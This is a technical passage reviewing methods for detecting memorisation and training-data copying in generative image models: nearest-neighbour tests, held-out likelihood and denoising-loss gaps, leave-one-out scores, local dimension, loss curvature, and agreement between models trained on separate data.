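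*Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) uses this check on models of 20 measurements taken from brain scans in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The researchers first matched the training and held-out sets by size and by the characteristics of the people in them. For the two networks tested, 49.8% and 50.0% of the samples were closer to the training set. These results are good evidence against widespread copying, but if 1% of the samples had been exact copies, the figure would have risen only to about 50.5%. Models that generate the scans themselves, rather than measurements taken from them, may also behave differently.

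van den Burg and Williams tried a similar comparison from the side of the training images. For each one, they divided the distance to the nearest held-out image by the distance to the nearest sample. The result had no strong correlation with their leave-one-out memorisation score, which they put down to the two measuring different things.

Meehan and colleagues avoid the need for sets of equal size by measuring every distance to the training set. Their *three-sample test* uses the training set, $n$ held-out examples and $m$ generated samples:

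1. For each held-out example and each generated sample, find the distance to the nearest training example.
2. Compare every generated distance with every held-out distance, and count the pairs in which the generated one is larger. This count is the *Mann–Whitney statistic* $U$.
3. Convert $U$ to a score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the model matches the true distribution:

$$Z=\frac{U-mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}} .$$

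Suppose the held-out distances are 3, 5 and 6, and the generated distances are 1, 2 and 4. The generated distance is larger in only one of the nine pairs (4 against 3), so $U=1$ and $Z=-1.5$. The samples look too close to the training set, but with so few points, a result this low or lower happens by chance one time in ten. With 30 points in each group and the same proportion of pairs, $Z$ would be −5.2, which would almost never occur by chance. Because $Z$ depends on the number of points as well as the amount of copying, scores from tests of different sizes are not comparable.

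A model can copy in one region and produce poor, distant samples in another, and the two can cancel out in a single overall score. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the space into cells with *k-means*, an algorithm that groups nearby training examples into $k$ clusters. They compute $Z$ in each cell and average the values, weighted by each cell's share of the held-out data. The average, $C_T$, is well below zero if the model copies and well above zero if its samples are too far from the training set. For example, if a cell with 80% of the held-out data scores −4 and another with the remaining 20% scores +6, $C_T$ is −2.

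### What the three-sample test found

Meehan and colleagues first tried the test on *two moons*, a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, with 2,000 training points. The model was a kernel density estimate, so they could produce any amount of copying by changing the kernel width. $C_T$ was close to zero at a width of about 0.13, which gave the highest held-out likelihood, and fell sharply at smaller widths.

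Most of the older measures did not detect copying. The Fréchet distance, computed on the raw points, was effectively the same for every width from the best one down to 0.001, where the model essentially resamples its training set. So was the result of a test that compares the number of points in each cell. Precision and recall curves, which measure how much the generated and real distributions overlap, also hardly changed.

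The exception was the *two-sample nearest-neighbour test*, which responded mildly. It pools equal numbers of training and generated points and predicts each point's group from the group of its nearest neighbour. If the two distributions match, the prediction is right about half the time. If every generated point coincides with a different training point, each point's nearest neighbour belongs to the other group, so the accuracy is zero.

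In practice the accuracy does not reach zero, because a model that copies at random repeats some training points and misses others. It misses about 37% of them when it generates as many samples as there are training points. Using only part of the training set makes the problem worse. On the MNIST handwritten digits, Meehan and colleagues could compare 10,000 samples with only 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, so most copies had no original in the comparison. In this test, the models that copied most scored closest to the ideal 50%.

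$C_T$ did better on MNIST. The researchers first compressed each digit to 64 numbers, because pixel distances are a poor guide to similarity. For kernel density estimates, $C_T$ responded strongly to copying, but it wrongly indicated slight copying at the best width. For variational autoencoders, it fell from above zero to below zero as the models grew.

The last experiment used BigGAN, an image generator trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones. Meehan and colleagues tested three ImageNet classes (coffee, soap bubbles and schooners) with 1,300 training images each. $C_T$ stayed well below zero except when they set the generator to produce nearly its full variety of images. But each class had only 50 held-out images, enough for three cells. They show one coffee cell as an example of copying, but its score was −1.46, which would not pass a standard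 significance test on its own.

Small datasets make this limitation worse. Suppose 1% of a model's samples are exact copies and the rest follow the true distribution. The generated distance is then larger in 49.5% of pairs instead of 50%. Even with unlimited generated samples and a single cell, the test would need about 13,000 held-out examples for an expected score of −2. If 10% of the samples are copies, it would need about 130. The test can therefore detect heavy copying, but someone with 500 scans cannot use it to rule out copies of a few patients' scans.

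### The data-copying rate

Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023) argue in *Data-Copying in Generative Models* that dividing the space into cells does not solve the problem of cancellation. Suppose 40% of samples are exact copies, so they are never farther from the training data than held-out points are. If the other 60% are poor enough to be farther away in 83% of pairs, generated samples are farther away in about half of all pairs, and the test detects no copying.

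Their alternative looks at each training example separately. A generated sample is a copy of a training example $x$ if it falls inside some ball $B$ centred on $x$ for which

$$q(B)\ge\lambda\,p(B)\quad\text{and}\quad p(B)\le\gamma,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the true and learned distributions. In other words, the model puts at least $\lambda$ times too much probability on a region that should be rare. The *data-copying rate* is the share of samples that are copies in this sense. It is 1 for a model that picks training examples at random and 0 for a perfect model, and unlike $C_T$ it has a direct meaning.

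They tested the idea on the two moons dataset, with 2,000 training points, $\lambda=20$ and $\gamma=0.00025$. Their model copied 20 of the training points with a little noise, and otherwise drew samples from a blurred version of the true distribution. When 10% of samples were copies, each of the 20 points received 0.5% of all samples, which is at least 20 times what a ball of the permitted size should contain. Their method detected the copying at this level and at every higher level they tried. They also ran Meehan and colleagues' test, using the score of the worst cell instead of the average. That test never detected copying with one cell. With five or ten cells it succeeded only when 40% of samples were copies, and with 20 cells it needed 30% to be copies.

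The method does not need held-out data, but it has to estimate the true probability of very small balls. With these settings, a ball contains on average at most half a training point, too few to estimate its probability by counting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead count the points in a larger ball and scale down. In $k$ dimensions, halving the radius divides the probability by $2^k$, provided the distribution is smooth. This works in two dimensions, but for images, researchers would have to estimate $k$. If their estimate were wrong by 5, a single halving would change the answer by a factor of 32, which is more than $\lambda$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that any method of this kind requires some smoothness, and they test their own only on the two moons dataset.

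The definition also depends on distance in the original data space. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a model could therefore reproduce its training photographs through a colour filter, or in black and white, without counting as a copier.

### Scores that barely depend on the training set

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared several tests on 41 generative models trained on four image datasets. They used the calibrated distance to search directly for copies among 100,000 images generated by each model. They found strong evidence that most of the CIFAR-10 models reproduced training images. On the three larger datasets they found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copies, although a few generated images closely matched the content of a training image.

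They then checked whether three automatic scores agreed with these counts: $C_T$, AuthPct (the percentage of samples judged authentic) and a score based on likelihood. In a controlled test, they made every sample in a set an increasingly close reconstruction of a training image, and all three scores changed as the reconstructions got closer. On real models trained on CIFAR-10, $C_T$ usually indicated more copying when a model produced more copies, but the other two scores did not reliably separate models with many copies from models with few.

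Stein and colleagues next replaced the training set with test images that the models had never seen, and recomputed $C_T$ and AuthPct. The models could not have copied these images, so a measure of copying should no longer differ between models. But both scores stayed close to their original values. They conclude that the scores depend mainly on something other than memorisation, and suggest that $C_T$ mostly reflects *mode shrinkage*, in which a model produces only the more typical part of the data, and AuthPct mostly reflects image quality. Typical samples lie where training examples are dense, so they can be close to the training set without being copies.

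This casts some doubt on the BigGAN result. Restricting the generator's variety deliberately produces mode shrinkage, and $C_T$ stayed low until the restriction was almost gone, so some of what looked like copying may have been lack of variety. This objection does not apply to the experiments on kernel density estimates, because the researchers controlled the copying directly.

Stein and colleagues recommend searching for copies with the calibrated distance, although it needs tuning and a lot of manual work. The work is more manageable for a small dataset, where one person can inspect the closest pairs. Replacing the training set, as they did, is also a useful check on any other distance measure. The neuroimaging comparison includes a similar check, because it measures the same samples against both training and held-out data, and a lack of variety or realism should affect both distances equally.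 This requires either a held-out set as large as the training set or a comparison with only part of the training set, which would miss copies of the rest.

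## What do likelihood and loss on unseen data reveal?

Researchers can check whether a model gives its training examples a higher likelihood, or a lower denoising error, than held-out examples. Unlike counting copies, this check covers every training example, including those the model rarely reproduces. But it measures how much the model depends on its training examples, not how often it outputs copies of them.

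### Calculating a likelihood

In a variational autoencoder, the decoder gives the probability $p(x|z)$ of an image $x$ for a code $z$. The likelihood of $x$ is the average of $p(x|z)$ over all codes, and there are far too many codes to average directly. The encoder $q(z|x)$ proposes codes that probably fit $x$, which gives a lower bound:

$$\log p(x)\ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

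The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises codes that are unusual under $p(z)$, the distribution the model draws codes from when it generates. Van den Burg and Williams instead use *importance sampling*, in which they draw codes from the encoder, weight each $p(x|z)$ by $p(z)/q(z|x)$, and average the results.

A *normalising flow* has an exact likelihood because it turns noise into data with an invertible function. If the function is $x=3z$, it stretches the space by three, so the density at $x$ is a third of the density at $z$. Flow matching models stretch the space gradually, and so do diffusion models whose sampler adds no fresh noise. If a path starts at $x_0$ and ends at $x_1$, then

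$$\log q(x_1)=\log p_0(x_0)-\int_0^1 \nabla\cdot v(x_t,t)\,dt,$$

where $p_0$ is the density of the starting noise. The divergence $\nabla\cdot v$ is positive where neighbouring paths spread apart and negative where they converge. In a model that copies, the paths converge on the training examples, so those get a very high likelihood.

Researchers usually report the NLL of images in *bits per dimension*, the number of bits divided by the number of pixel values. Pixel values are whole numbers, so researchers first add a little noise to make them continuous, and the kind of noise affects the result. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (Song, Murray and colleagues, 2021) reports 3.16 bits per dimension for one CIFAR-10 model with uniform noise and 3.04 for the same model with noise from a trained network. Likelihoods from papers that treat pixels differently are therefore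 not comparable.

### Why held-out denoising loss bounds the divergence

Song and colleagues prove that a diffusion model with an accurate denoiser must also have a learned distribution $q$ close to the true distribution $p$. Converted to noise levels, their bound is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\le\int\frac{1}{\sigma^3}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|D(x;\sigma)-D_p(x;\sigma)\|^2\,d\sigma+\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,\pi),$$

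where $D_p$ is the best denoiser for the true distribution. The last term compares fully noised data, $p_T$, with the pure noise $\pi$ from which sampling starts, and is usually tiny.

We can compare models even though $D_p$ is unknown. On fresh data, the denoising loss at each noise level is the squared distance between $D$ and $D_p$ plus an error that no denoiser can remove. This error is the same for every model, so the held-out loss, weighted by $1/\sigma^3$, ranks models by their bound. Training loss can't be used for this ranking, because the memorising optimum has the lowest training loss.

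In the kernel example with training points 0 and 1, the memorising optimum maps the held-out point 0.4 to 0 at low noise, a squared error of 0.16. If sampling stops at noise level 0.05, the integral of $0.16/\sigma^3$ is $0.16/(2\times0.05^2)=32$, nearly all of it from the lowest noise levels. The generalisation gap of the narrow kernel estimate is also 32. As the final noise level approaches zero, the bound goes to infinity.

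The theorem applies to samplers that add fresh noise at every step. Song and colleagues stress that it gives no guarantee for the deterministic sampler, whose likelihood can be computed exactly, although the bound held in all their experiments. For the CIFAR-10 model above, the bound was 3.28 bits per dimension and the deterministic sampler's NLL was 3.16, a difference of about 370 bits per image. If one image's bound is slightly lower than another's, that is therefore weak evidence that its likelihood is higher.

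The deterministic case is harder because its likelihood depends on the divergence of the velocity field, which can have a large error even when the error in the velocity is small. Adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to the velocity changes it by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 10. Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* that matching the score is not enough to maximise this likelihood, but that matching it while also controlling the errors in its higher derivatives is enough. *Improving Flow Matching by Aligning Flow Divergence* (2026) trains flow models to match the divergence as well as the velocity, and describes efficient control of the KL divergence as an open problem.

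Ordinary flow matching loss bounds a weaker quantity, the *Wasserstein distance*, which is roughly how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. *Generative Modeling with Continuous Flows* (2026) shows that this distance is at most $e^\Lambda$ times the square root of the excess loss, where $\Lambda$ limits the total steepness of the velocity field along the flow. If $\Lambda=5$, that factor is about 148. The Wasserstein distance stays finite for a model that only copies its training examples, and is small if those examples are dense, so it penalises copying much less than the KL divergence does.

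### The gap at each noise level

A loss averaged over all noise levels can hide a difference between training and held-out data. Kaiser and Kollmann therefore measured the *relative generalisation gap* at each level separately:

$$G(\sigma)=\frac{L_{\text{held-out}}(\sigma)}{L_{\text{train}}(\sigma)}-1,$$

where the two losses are the denoiser's mean squared errors on held-out and training images. Errors of 12 and 10 give a gap of 0.2. They used 64 noise levels from 0.002 to 80, with 8,192 images at each, and gave an image the same noise pattern every time so that chance differences in the noise would not affect comparisons between models. They tested the model of Karras and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and its successor, EDM2, on ImageNet.

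All the models had a gap between training error and held-out error. The gap was largest at intermediate noise levels and dropped sharply on either side. It grew with training time and model size, and the models trained on the small CIFAR datasets overfitted much more than ImageNet models of similar size. After enough training, the held-out error at intermediate noise began to rise while the training error kept falling.

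When an image is very noisy, the denoiser's best guess is close to the average image, and when there is very little noise, it is close to the input itself. At both extremes, training and held-out images are about equally hard to denoise. At noise levels in between, the denoiser has to supply missing detail, and a model close to the memorising optimum takes it from the training images, so held-out images are harder to denoise. Kaiser and Kollmann reproduced this pattern with their circle of training points, using a version of the memorising optimum with an adjustable error. The gap between training and held-out points grew when they reduced the error or the number of training points.

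CIFAR and ImageNet differ in more than size, so comparing them gives only indirect evidence about the effect of dataset size. In a second, better-controlled experiment, Kaiser and Kollmann retrained the CIFAR-10 model several times, dividing the same images into more classes each time and giving the model each image's class as an input. With more classes, and so fewer images in each, the gap grew and moved towards higher noise levels.

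Sesmat, Meseguer-Brocal and Peeters (2026), in *Where Flow Matching Leaks*, found the same bell-shaped gap in flow matching models of audio and images. They also derived where it should peak if noise and data are both Gaussian with equal spread in every direction:

$$t^*=\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2},$$

where $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations of the noise and the data. If they are equal, the peak is halfway through the flow. If the noise has standard deviation 1 and the data 0.5, it is at 0.8. At that point a linear rule cannot predict the velocity from the current position, so the network has to fit finer structure, some of it peculiar to the training examples. The bell shape appeared throughout their experiments, but the formula located the peak correctly only when the data roughly met its assumptions.

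Sesmat and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary monitoring misses this gap. First, monitoring averages over noise levels, so a 20% gap across a tenth of them is only about 2% overall if every level counts equally. Second, the network is still getting better at denoising in general, so its held-out loss can keep falling while the gap widens.

A gap does not prove that a model outputs copies. Kaiser and Kollmann use "structural memorization" for any systematic difference between a model's behaviour on training and unseen data, whether or not any sample is a copy. They compared the denoiser's guesses from partly finished samples with the 20 most similar training images and the 20 most similar held-out images of the same class. With longer training, the guesses moved closer to the training images than to the held-out ones, but they also became more similar to the held-out images. A rising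 held-out loss therefore does not necessarily mean that the samples are getting worse.

This measurement doesn't require generating samples, but the held-out set must be large enough that the training and held-out scans are about equally hard to denoise. With 50 held-out scans, a few unusual patients could create a gap in loss between the two groups or hide one.

### Leaving one example out

A gap between two groups does not identify the individual examples responsible. The *leave-one-out memorisation score* of van den Burg and Williams does, by comparing models trained with and without one example $x_i$ from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

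$$M_i=\log P(x_i\mid\mathcal{D})-\log P(x_i\mid\mathcal{D}\setminus\{x_i\}).$$

$P$ is an average over training runs, because runs with different random starting points produce different models. A score of 10 means that the example is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times likelier when the model has trained on it. For the kernel estimate with training points 0 and 1, leaving out the point at 1 gives these scores:

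| Width | Log-density at 1, trained on 0 and 1 | Log-density at 1, trained on 0 only | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.38 | −197.9 | 199 |
| 0.5 | −0.79 | −2.23 | 1.4 |
| 5 | −2.54 | −2.55 | 0.01 |

Retraining a neural network once for every example would take too long, so van den Burg and Williams leave out many examples at a time:

1. Split the dataset at random into $K$ equal parts, called folds.
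2. Train $K$ models, each on all the folds but one.
3. Calculate the probability of every example under every model.
4. Repeat the whole procedure $L$ times with new random splits.
5. For each example, average the probabilities from the models that trained on it, do the same for the models that did not, and take the logarithm of the ratio.

With $K=L=10$, this takes 100 models, and every example is in the training data of 90 of them. For a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10, the scores ranged from about −180 to about 900, with a median of 97. The median corresponds to a factor of $e^{97}$ for the whole image, or about 3% for each of its 3,072 values. Van den Burg and Williams know of no general threshold for a high score, and advise against comparing scores between datasets.

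The score can show that a model depends on an image even if no sample lands near it, which a nearest-neighbour test cannot do. Some of the highest-scoring CIFAR-10 images look ordinary, and for a model of celebrity faces, more than half of the images with the top 5% of scores had log-probabilities within the central 90% of the range. In one run on handwritten digits, the top scores were already large before any gap opened between training and held-out loss, so stopping at the first sign of a gap would not have prevented them.

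The main weakness of this score is that it tends to be low for duplicated images, which are the ones models are most likely to copy. If a photograph appears twice in the training set, leaving out one version changes little, because the other is still there. With ten folds, both versions are left out together only about one time in ten.

The score also requires a likelihood, which is difficult to calculate for diffusion models. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) defined the score for these models in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, but did not calculate it directly. Instead, they removed the ten most-copied images together, retrained the model once, and compared denoising losses.

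### Feature Likelihood Divergence

Some generators have no usable likelihood at all. Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, build one from the samples, in a way that penalises copies:

1. Pass the generated, training and held-out images through a trained network, usually DINOv2, and keep the features.
2. Place a Gaussian on each generated sample, as in a kernel density estimate.
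3. Give each Gaussian its own width, choosing the widths that make the *training* images most likely.
4. Calculate the NLL of the *held-out* images, rescaled so that a perfect generator scores about zero.

A lower score is better. The third step penalises copies because a Gaussian is narrower when its sample is closer to a training image. Suppose the training points are 0 and 1, the held-out point is 0.4, and a model generates 0.3 and 0.8. The best widths are about 0.37 and 0.20, and the density at 0.4 is about 0.66. If the model generates 0.001 and 0.999 instead, both widths shrink to 0.001. The held-out point is then almost 400 widths from the nearest sample, so the density there is practically zero.

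Jiralerspong and colleagues tested the method by gradually replacing good CIFAR-10 samples with training images. In some versions they blurred, cropped or otherwise altered all the images in the same way. The difference between the scores on training and held-out images was the only measure that consistently detected the copies under every alteration, though less clearly under large ones. The corresponding difference in FID was small and erratic. $C_T$ worked for all but the largest alterations, but only when copies made up a substantial share of the samples.

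The overall score is less useful for detecting copying because it combines novelty with fidelity and variety. Jiralerspong and colleagues found that fidelity affected it most and novelty least, unless every sample was a copy. Of the six ImageNet models they compared, the one with the best score (1.98) also had the largest gap between training and held-out images. The gap is therefore a more useful sign of copying, as are the individual Gaussians that give a training image an unusually high density. Sorting CIFAR-10 samples by this density revealed near-copies from all the models shown.

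The method works for any kind of generator, but it needs held-out data and features that suit the images. Features learned from everyday photographs may not distinguish one patient's scan from another's.

### Local dimension

Comparing training and held-out data cannot reveal every kind of copying. If the true distribution repeatedly produces one exact image, a perfect model will too, and the image will be as likely in the held-out set as in the training set. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that covers this case, the *local intrinsic dimension*. It is the number of independent ways an image can vary while remaining one the model would generate. The dimension is 0 for an exact copy and 1 if the model always reproduces a poster's layout but varies one colour.

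Researchers can estimate the dimension from how quickly the density at a point rises as the noise shrinks. In a two-dimensional space, halving the noise level quadruples the density at an isolated point (dimension 0), doubles it on a line (dimension 1), and leaves it about the same inside a filled region (dimension 2). Each missing dimension contributes a factor of two. The score determines this rate of change, so researchers can estimate the dimension from a trained diffusion model without generating any samples.

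Ross and colleagues distinguish two causes of a low dimension. In *overfitting-driven* memorisation, the model's dimension is lower than the true distribution's, so more data or a better model should help. In *data-driven* memorisation, the true dimension is itself low, and only changing the data or the sampling will help. They put duplicated images in the second group. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) instead treats duplication as a fault in how the data was sampled, and does not regard a low true dimension as undesirable memorisation. Which view fits depends on how the true distribution is defined. If an image is in the dataset twice because someone downloaded it twice, the later paper's view seems more natural.

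Ross and colleagues generated 50,000 images from each of two CIFAR-10 models and labelled the likely copies by hand. Copies generally had lower estimated dimensions than other samples. Most exact copies were of training images that already had a low dimension. Partial copies had a low dimension in the diffusion model even though their originals were not unusually simple, which suggests overfitting. For Stable Diffusion, the estimated dimension was lower for 86 training images that the model was already known to copy than for 4,251 others, and estimating it did not require their captions.

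The overlap between the groups is a problem because a plain image can vary in only a few ways, whether or not it is a copy. Some estimates for Stable Diffusion were negative, so only the order of the estimates is meaningful. No estimator of the true dimension works for images of that size, so the two causes are hard to tell apart in large models.

### Loss curvature

Sule and colleagues measure how sharply the denoising loss curves around a clean image. If a model has learned one training image very precisely, the loss should be low at that image and rise steeply around it. Their measure, *input loss curvature*, is the sum of all the squared second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values.

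One study trained models on 128 to 4,096 ImageNet images and on 128 or 10,240 greyscale faces, and tracked the memorised fraction among 10,000 samples. For the faces, the curvature on training images was already rising before copying accelerated, so it gave no clear warning. The curvature on held-out images was more informative because it followed the training curvature at first and separated from it at about the step where copying began to accelerate.

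On ImageNet, every model except the one trained on 4,096 images eventually produced only copies of training images, yet the held-out loss fell throughout training. This is strong evidence that a falling held-out loss does not rule out copying. The falling loss seems to conflict with the rising held-out error that Kaiser and Kollmann found, but they measured error at each noise level separately, and averaging across noise levels may explain some of the difference.

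Curvature does not yet provide a practical rule for when to stop training. Sule and colleagues propose stopping when the relative difference between the two curvatures peaks, but on ImageNet most of the models were already copying heavily by then. An image's curvature also does not predict how often the model copies it. Computing the measure requires held-out images but no generated samples. The evidence so far comes from only two datasets.

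## What do two models trained on separate data have in common?

Researchers can also test how much a model depends on its training examples by training a second model on entirely different ones. If the two models share no training images but still generate the same new image, it cannot be a copy of an image that only one of them has seen. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tried this with photographs of faces in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*.

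### Two models and one noise image

They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, reduced to 80 × 80 pixels. The experiment has four steps:

1. Remove near-duplicate images from the dataset.
2. Draw two subsets of $N$ images each, with no image in both.
3. Train one denoiser on each subset, using the same network design with 7.6 million parameters.
4. Start both samplers from the same noise image and compare the results.

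They repeated this for $N$ = 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. With up to 100 images, the two models generated different faces, each nearly identical to one in that model's own training set. With 1,000, the samples still resembled training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two models generated nearly the same face, and it did not resemble any image in either training set.

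Even then, the agreement was not perfect, and in one pair the two sampling paths separated about halfway and ended at different faces. But the general result held for photographs of bedrooms and for a smaller network of about 700,000 parameters, which needed only 20,000 bedroom images per model at 32 × 32 pixels. Pavlova and Wei (2025) replicated the result on CelebA in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* and found similar results with two other training objectives.

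Unlike a nearest-neighbour test, this comparison does not need a threshold for how close a sample must be to a training image to count as a copy. It should also detect collages, which nearest-neighbour tests can miss. With 100 bedroom images, the models assembled samples from patches of training photographs, and two models trained on different photographs are unlikely to assemble the same picture. Removing duplicates still matters, because two models could agree by copying a photograph that appears in both subsets.

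The test suits diffusion and flow models in particular. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, point out that the data distribution determines the score uniquely, so two models that learn the same distribution should turn the same noise into the same image. In a variational autoencoder, by contrast, rotating the space of codes changes which code produces which image without changing the learned distribution, so two equally good autoencoders can produce completely different images from the same code.

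### Why agreement does not show that a model is right

The expected error of a denoiser has two parts. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be denoisers trained on independent datasets of the same size, $\bar D$ the average over all such datasets, and $D_p$ the best denoiser for the true distribution. At any noisy image,

$$\mathbb{E}\|D_1-D_p\|^2=\underbrace{\|\bar D-D_p\|^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|D_1-\bar D\|^2}_{\text{variance}},\qquad \mathbb{E}\|D_1-D_2\|^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\|D_1-\bar D\|^2 .$$

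The *variance* is the part of the error that depends on which examples are in the training set, and the disagreement between two models is exactly twice the variance. A copier has high variance because new training data gives it new images to copy. The experiment does not measure the *bias*, the error that all the models share, because $D_p$ does not appear in the second equation. For example, two models that output the same plain grey square whatever their training data would show no disagreement at all.

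Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-zero variance, a definition they describe as "agnostic to model bias". This is a weaker requirement than producing samples that are both new and faithful to the true distribution. They judge bias by how good the samples look, but acknowledge that good-looking samples do not guarantee low bias. They attribute the quality of the samples to the networks' built-in tendency towards oscillating patterns that follow the contours in an image, which suits photographs.

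The test also halves the training data, which is a problem when the dataset is small. Someone with 500 scans can train each model on only 250. If those two models agree, a model trained on all 500 probably depends even less on its particular examples. If they disagree, the full model might still generalise.

Other researchers have built on this comparison. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) repeats the comparison throughout training. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (Pai, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a sample reveals about which training set produced it.

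### Agreement without the main pattern

Maillard and Goldt, in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, work out what agreement implies for a model simple enough to solve exactly. The data are Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction except one, $u$, where it is $1+\beta$. The direction $u$ represents the main pattern in the data, such as the lighting in a set of portraits, and $\beta$ is its strength. The generative model estimates the covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ from $n$ examples and turns a noise vector $z$ into the sample $\hat\Sigma^{1/2}z$.

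They define three overlaps. Each is the absolute cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 0 for unrelated vectors and 1 for vectors along the same line:

- The *memorisation overlap* $m$ compares a sample with the most similar training example, averaged over $z$.
- The *convergence overlap* $q$ compares the samples that two models, trained on independent datasets, generate from the same $z$, again averaged over $z$.
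- The *subspace overlap* $Q$ compares the two models' main directions, meaning the direction in which each learned distribution varies most.

When the dimension $d$ is much larger than the number of examples $n$, $m$ doesn't depend on $d$. It is 1 for a single example and then falls roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln n/n}$, to about 0.30 for 100 examples and 0.12 for 1,000. A linear model trained on several examples outputs random mixtures of them rather than copying any one of them, so this is memorisation only in a loose sense. Wang and colleagues leave copying out of their theory of a similar model for that reason.

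The other two overlaps change when $n$ is comparable to $d$. Convergence rises smoothly. Recovery of the main direction stays at zero until $n=d/\beta^2$, and beyond that point

$$Q=\frac{\beta^2 n/d-1}{\beta\,(1+\beta n/d)} .$$

So recovery begins at $n=4d$ for a weak signal of 0.5 and at $n=d/16$ for a strong signal of 4. The table's values come from their formulas for large $d$ and leave out the small constant that they sometimes add to the estimated variances.

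| Examples $n$ | Convergence $q$ | Recovery $Q$, signal 0.5 | Recovery $Q$, signal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d/16$ | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| $d/4$ | 0.23 | 0 | 0.38 |
| $d$ | 0.72 | 0 | 0.75 |
| $4d$ | 0.94 | 0 | 0.93 |
| $16d$ | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

With a weak signal and $n=4d$, the two models generate nearly the same samples, but their main directions are unrelated to each other and to the true one. The convergence overlap does not reflect this because the main direction is only one of the $d$ directions combined in a sample. For large $d$, $q$ does not depend on $\beta$.

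### The distances that the overlaps track

The two overlaps correspond to different distances between the learned and true distributions. Convergence controls the Kullback–Leibler divergence per dimension, which Maillard and Goldt bound from above and below by functions of $q$. Without the added constant, the divergence is at least $-\tfrac12\ln q$. They take it from the learned distribution to the true one, the reverse of the direction that held-out NLL measures. The divergence does not depend on the signal, because rescaling both distributions in the same way leaves it unchanged, and rescaling them along $u$ until the true variance there is 1 removes the signal from the problem.

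Recovery is linked to the *maximum-sliced distance*, which is the largest difference between the two distributions when both are projected onto the same line. For these Gaussians, it equals half the largest difference in variance along any direction. As $Q$ approaches 1, the distance shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{1-Q}$.

This second link holds only when $\beta\ge1+\sqrt{d/n}$, so it never applies to a signal weaker than 1. Signals weaker than 1 are also the ones for which recovery begins only after $n$ has passed $d$ and the samples largely agree. For these signals, ordinary estimation error in other directions determines the distance. Two models can still agree while missing the main direction, but the maximum-sliced distance would not reveal the miss.

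### The check on real denoisers

The comparison is harder with photographs because coarse, low-frequency patterns account for most of the variation between them. Any two models quickly learn those same patterns, so $Q$ is high from the start. Maillard and Goldt therefore split each image into spatial frequencies with a Fourier transform, rescale every frequency to the same variance, and look for the main direction in what remains. This gives a *rotated subspace overlap*, $Q^*$.

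They trained convolutional denoisers on separate subsets of CelebA, with four runs for each dataset size. The ordinary $Q$ was uninformative, but $Q^*$ rose sharply at a particular dataset size, while $q$ rose gradually. They found the same sharp rise in $Q^*$ for images that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had generated for the original experiment. As a control, they fitted the linear model to photographs after scrambling the relationships between frequencies but keeping the strength of each frequency. $Q^*$ then stayed near zero, and the other two overlaps did not change. This is good evidence that $Q^*$ detects real structure that $q$ misses, although the value of $Q^*$ depends on the choice of the Fourier transform.

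$Q$ and $Q^*$ both compare two models with each other, not with the truth. In the Gaussian case, the two models' errors are independent and random, so the models can agree only by finding the true direction. But neural networks of the same design may make the same mistake. Maillard and Goldt give the example of data with several clusters, where two models that leave out the same clusters can produce nearly identical samples and still be far from the true distribution. For instance, if one in twenty brain scans shows an abnormality and both networks smooth it away, they will agree on healthy-looking brains. Held-out likelihood would expose this error if the held-out set contained some of the abnormal scans.

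### How much agreement the mean and covariance explain

Wang and colleagues found that much of the agreement comes from the mean and covariance of the training data. They trained two convolutional networks and two transformers on separate sets of 30,000 faces at 32 × 32 pixels. All four turned the same noise into similar images, which were closer to each other than to the nearest training images. A Gaussian model that uses only the mean and covariance of the faces also produced visibly similar images, and it was even more consistent between datasets. Two large random samples of faces have almost the same mean and covariance, so any models that learn these statistics will agree to some extent.

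They tested this by splitting the data into halves that differed in mean or variance along one of the main directions of variation. Models trained on these halves agreed much less. Samples closer to the Gaussian prediction also agreed better between datasets, but the correlation was only 0.24, so the mean and covariance do not explain all of the agreement.

Their theory describes how a finite dataset affects a linear denoiser. With unlimited data, the best linear denoiser keeps a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$ of a noisy image's deviation from the mean, in a direction where the clean data have variance $\lambda$. With $n$ examples, it behaves on average as if the noise variance were a larger number $\kappa$, given by

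$$\kappa=\sigma^2+\frac{\kappa}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa}.$$

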